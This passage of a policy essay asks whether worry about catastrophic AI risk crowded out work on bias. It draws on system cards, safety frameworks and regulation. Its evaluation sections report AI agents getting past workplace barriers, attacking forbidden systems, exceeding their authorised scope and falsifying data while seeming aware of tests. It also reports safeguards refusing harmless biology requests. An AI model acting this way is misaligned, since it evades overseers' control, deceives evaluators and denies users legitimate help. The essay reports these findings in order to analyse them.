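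A threshold also doesn't guarantee that a company will stop. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. GovAI thought it better for a company to be honest about such constraints than to retain promises it won't follow. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies heavily on published risk reports and outside review. Anthropic has also authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects part of its board, to request such reviews. Outsiders have less say at Google DeepMind. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the April 2026 update overall, but criticises it for still depending on the company's own judgement.

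People don't agree on the right share of women in pictures of engineers, which is a practical reason for leaving bias out. Companies could still choose a limit. For example, a developer could promise not to release an image generator if women's share of the pictures was, on average, more than 20 percentage points below their share of the workforce. All four versions of Stable Diffusion that Gupta and Brown tested would have failed. With a limit of 25 points, only version 3 Medium would have passed. Such a rule would be no more arbitrary than the dollar figures in the existing frameworks, and much easier to check.

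### What OpenAI tested before releasing Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the company's safety tests of Astra, which it began releasing on 3 September 2026. None of the card's ten main sections is about bias or fairness. The closest result is on hateful content. Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on requests that combine text and images, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

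Other everyday harms get much more attention. OpenAI tested Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence, on factual mistakes that users had reported, and on medical questions. Astra did better than Sol in all six categories of tests for users under 18, which covered subjects such as eating disorders and emotional dependence. OpenAI chose difficult conversations for most of these tests, so the scores don't show how often Astra fails in ordinary use. OpenAI says a model's behaviour has to meet its "safety bar" but doesn't state a score that would block a release.

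The tests of agents and of dangerous requests showed larger improvements.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused disguised requests about severe biological harm | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Refused disguised requests about moderate violence | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| Tried to get around a warning or barrier at work | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a forbidden system during an extremely hard hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
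| Caused an unintended outcome in office tasks | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Same tasks, with instructions on when to ask the user first | 8.0% | 3.0% |

The first two rows exaggerate the improvement because the prompts came from automated attackers OpenAI had told to defeat its earlier models. The last two rows are more informative. Instructions on when to ask for permission more than halved Sol's unintended outcomes but hardly changed Astra's. Astra had apparently learned to be careful without them, which matters because customers don't always write good instructions.

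OpenAI created the forbidden-system test after the Hugging Face break-in and says it didn't train Astra on similar traps. It had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, and that training seems to have carried over to this test. The result supports the idea that training agents to respect limits in one task helps in another. It isn't evidence that training against stereotypes or insults would do the same.

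OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with both models. Its monitoring system flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's for serious misbehaviour, such as using a secret password without permission. Astra's rate was about one task in 1,600. If customers gave it 10 million tasks a day, that rate would produce about 6,300 cases a day, though OpenAI warns that the rate may differ outside the company.

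Outside testers reported less reassuring results. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked simulated outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention the internet, but in only 2 of 500 when they more clearly forbade it. Clear rules evidently help a lot, though real instructions often leave gaps. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But at the highest reasoning setting, Astra showed awareness of being tested in about half the samples, and Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not strong evidence either way.

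### Which results had consequences

OpenAI changed its plans because of Astra's hacking results. In one exercise, Astra found unknown flaws in a widely used web browser and built a working attack in 29 hours. Experts then noticed that the test version lacked some protections, and Astra adapted the attack to the official version in another 12 hours. Astra also took control of a well-protected operating system in under 12 hours.

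OpenAI had already warned on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out a Critical rating, the highest in its framework. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it cited that possibility and the Hugging Face break-in as reasons to strengthen its safeguards. It paused internal work that didn't meet the new rules, encrypted copies of the model, and required new alignment tests before staff could use the model widely.

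OpenAI still released Astra after the Critical rating, but the rating led it to add two safeguards. A system now monitors the model's reasoning and actions for misbehaviour whenever customers let it use tools, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* says comes at "significant compute cost". OpenAI also limited some of the model's hacking abilities to vetted security experts.

These precautions also block some harmless requests from ordinary users. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, found that Astra's safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests they were supposed to refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol. But they also refused 4.7% of harmless biology requests, up from 1%.

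None of this explains why the main part of the card leaves out bias. OpenAI estimates that one portion of its automated search for ways around Astra's safeguards used 200,000 hours of computing on a standard chip, which would cost $400,000 at $2 an hour. Gupta and Brown measured gender bias with 8,000 pictures, which would cost a tiny fraction of that. Researchers' time is scarcer than computing, but a company that can afford such a search can also afford a bias test. OpenAI probably left bias out of the main part because it doesn't consider it important enough to report in detail.

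### Anthropic's tests for bias

In one of its system cards, Anthropic lists three tests under "bias and integrity": political even-handedness, election integrity and BBQ, the question-answering test of social bias that Ren and colleagues discussed. The same chapter also covers harmful requests, child safety, suicide and eating disorders. A separate chapter covers agents, including whether people can use them for malicious coding or influence campaigns.

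The political test uses pairs of prompts. For example, a tester might ask for one essay in favour of higher taxes and another in favour of lower taxes, then compare the two. According to *Anthropic Releases New Evaluation Showing Claude’s Political Even-Handedness*, the comparison covers depth, accuracy and engagement, and Anthropic has published the method for other companies to use. The test measures a different harm from stereotyping, since a model could treat both parties fairly and still write weaker references for women.

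At Anthropic, as at OpenAI, the tests with formal consequences are about severe harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 says the company's scaling policy required tests on chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and high-stakes misalignment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, found the model no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, then the company's most capable generally available model, and raised no new alignment concerns. In September, the *System Card* (2026) for Anthropic's next top model described two versions, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different levels of safeguards. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block some tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A dangerous capability can therefore determine which version a customer gets.

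### Gemini's pictures and GPT-6.1 Astra

Companies have held back products because of both kinds of harm, but the two best-known cases are not mirror images.

In February 2024, about three weeks after its launch, Google suspended the Gemini feature that made pictures of people. Users had posted pictures it made of racially diverse Nazi-era soldiers, along with other historically inaccurate pictures. Google explained that it had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range made no sense. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Google began restoring the feature for some subscribers about six months later, with a newer model.

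Google acted because of a clumsy attempt to correct stereotypes, and there is no sign that the stereotypes themselves would have stopped the product. SDXL stayed popular for years although it drew far too few women in many jobs. Part of the difference is that one picture of a Black Nazi soldier is obviously wrong and spreads quickly online, whereas no single picture reveals a shortage of female engineers. A company that wants to avoid embarrassment therefore has more reason to fear correcting too much than too little.

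In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Google, by contrast, acted only after its feature had failed in public.

The decision shows that a fault in an agent's behaviour can stop a release, even when the model can do nothing its predecessor couldn't. It doesn't prove that OpenAI was thinking mainly about extinction, because commercial reasons also favoured delay. Customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, and another break-in would have damaged the company's reputation and invited lawsuits. The commercial reasons to delay a release over bias in pictures are weaker, and fear of catastrophe doesn't add to them.

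### Britain removes bias from its institute's work

When the British government launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, it said the institute would study risks ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI. On 14 February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

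This decision fits the distraction hypothesis better than the other government decisions do, because one public body with one budget was responsible for both kinds of harm, then stopped working on one to concentrate on more severe threats.

However, fraud and child abuse are also present harms, and the institute gained a new team to work on criminal uses of AI. The government was putting harms that concern the police and security services ahead of those that concern equality, not future harms ahead of present ones. Dropping free speech along with bias also suggests that ministers wanted to avoid subjects that divide political parties. Three days earlier, Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign an international declaration on inclusive AI in Paris, where the American vice-president, JD Vance, attacked heavy regulation. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the change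 would help the economy grow.

Concern about severe harm probably made the change easier by giving the institute a clear alternative mission, though the public statements don't show that it was the main reason. British employers who use a discriminatory hiring tool are still subject to the Equality Act, which predates the institute by 13 years. But the country lost a technically skilled public body that could have tested such tools.

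### Different dates in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers both kinds of harm through separate sets of duties.

| | High-risk uses | The most capable general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Software that ranks job applicants | A model that powers chatbots and agents |
| Main duties | Check data for bias, keep records, allow human oversight | Assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents |
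| Who must comply | Companies and public bodies in many sectors | A small number of developers |
| Original date | August 2026 for most uses, August 2027 for AI in regulated products | August 2025, with enforcement a year later |
| Present date | December 2027 and August 2028 | Unchanged |

Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Most of the Act's duties to prevent discrimination in high-risk uses won't apply for another year or more. If software unfairly rejects a job applicant in early 2027, she can still sue under older equality laws, but she may have less evidence because the Act won't yet have required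 the supplier to check its training data for bias.

The delay came from a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026. The Commission justified the delay by saying that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. Industry had also lobbied hard, and in July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause on both sets of duties. They got a delay of 12 to 16 months, and only for high-risk uses. This outcome would make sense if the missing standards and the number of companies affected both mattered. Developers of general-purpose models already had a code of practice to follow, while thousands of companies that buy or sell hiring software had nothing similar.

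The reasons given for the delay do not include fear of extinction. From December 2026, the same amendments ban AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent or depict child abuse. Lawmakers were therefore willing to act quickly on some present harms, especially those that few businesses would defend.

The rules for general-purpose models reflect concern about catastrophe, and they may give bias less attention. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights, so widespread discrimination could count. But the code of practice names four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. GovAI notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for the Act and for laws in California and New York. Legislators who adopt the companies' list of severe harms also leave out the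 harms missing from it.

### American rules on bias

In July 2025 President Trump signed the order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which required federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The administration saw efforts to correct stereotypes as a form of bias, and the order gave the example of a model, apparently Gemini, that had changed the race or sex of historical figures in pictures.

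The order governs only federal purchases, but a developer that wants government contracts may prefer to train one model for all its customers. An earlier order may matter more for allocative harm. In April 2025, Trump told agencies to give less priority to cases of disparate impact, in which a practice disadvantages a group without anyone intending it to. If a hiring tool selects 30% of male applicants and 15% of female applicants, women's selection rate is half that of men, well below the four-fifths that American regulators have long used as a warning sign. An agency that pursues only deliberate discrimination could ignore the tool if nobody meant to exclude women.

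Party politics explains both orders well. They openly attack diversity programmes, and neither argues that regulators should spend the time on extinction risk instead. The administration's AI plan of July 2025 rejected work on bias but kept some work on severe harm, calling for tests of advanced models for national security risks. But opposition to diversity programmes was central to Trump's politics long before people outside the field worried about AI agents.

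In Colorado, the cost to industry was more important. A 2024 state law would have required developers and users of AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations about its effect on technology companies. In August 2025, after companies had lobbied for changes and legislators had failed to agree on any, the state postponed the law's start from February to the end of June 2026. In December 2025, Trump signed an order against burdensome state AI laws. In it, he singled out Colorado's law, claiming it might force models to give false answers to avoid treating groups differently.

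Other states went ahead with their rules, so American regulators have not stopped working on bias. California's rules on discrimination by automated hiring systems took effect in October 2025, and an Illinois law on AI in employment followed in January 2026.

### State laws on the most powerful models

California and New York have also passed laws aimed at catastrophic harm. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers of advanced AI to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

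SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. That is far below OpenAI's threshold of thousands of people, but discrimination would still fall outside the definition because its harm is spread across many small incidents, such as a million unfair rejections by hiring software.

Legislators may find laws on advanced AI models easier to pass than laws on discrimination, whichever harm they think is worse. Suppose a law on advanced models costs ten developers a total of $100 million, or $10 million each, while one on hiring software costs 50,000 employers a total of $1 billion, or $20,000 each. The second law costs ten times as much and gives 5,000 times as many organisations a reason to complain to their representatives. It might still be the better law if it protected enough people.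 But rules on catastrophe could advance while rules on bias stalled, even if nobody had decided to give up one for the other.

### What this means for the distraction hypothesis

Critics can point out that several institutions reduced their work on bias while others increased their work on catastrophic risk. This pattern supports the distraction hypothesis only if the increase caused the reduction.

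| Decision | Most likely main cause | Sign that concern about catastrophe contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Companies set no threshold for bias | Frameworks cover only severe harm | Strong |
| Google suspended Gemini's pictures of people | Public ridicule | None |
| Britain narrowed its institute's remit | Security, growth and politics | Some |
| The EU postponed duties on high-risk uses | Missing standards and cost to industry | None |
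| Trump's orders on bias | Party politics | None |
| Colorado postponed its law | Cost to industry | None |

The hypothesis fits companies best. People worried about catastrophe designed the frameworks that now determine which test results can delay a product. But companies had no such thresholds for bias before 2023, so the frameworks gave the power to stop releases to people working on other harms without taking it from people working on discrimination.

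The evidence suggests that industry and party politics mostly explain how governments divide their effort. If nobody had ever worried about extinction, Trump would still have opposed diversity programmes, and employers would still have objected to Colorado's law. A trade-off between work on everyday harms and work on existential risk is plausible only in Britain. The AI Security Institute's spending records from before and after February 2025 could help show whether money for work on bias went to work on weapons and agents or to work on crime.

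Anthropic's practice also counts against a strong version of the hypothesis. Few companies have given stronger warnings about catastrophe, yet Anthropic's system cards still report tests for social bias, while the main sections of OpenAI's card for Astra don't. Evidently a company can worry about catastrophe and keep measuring bias, so that worry alone doesn't explain why a company would stop.
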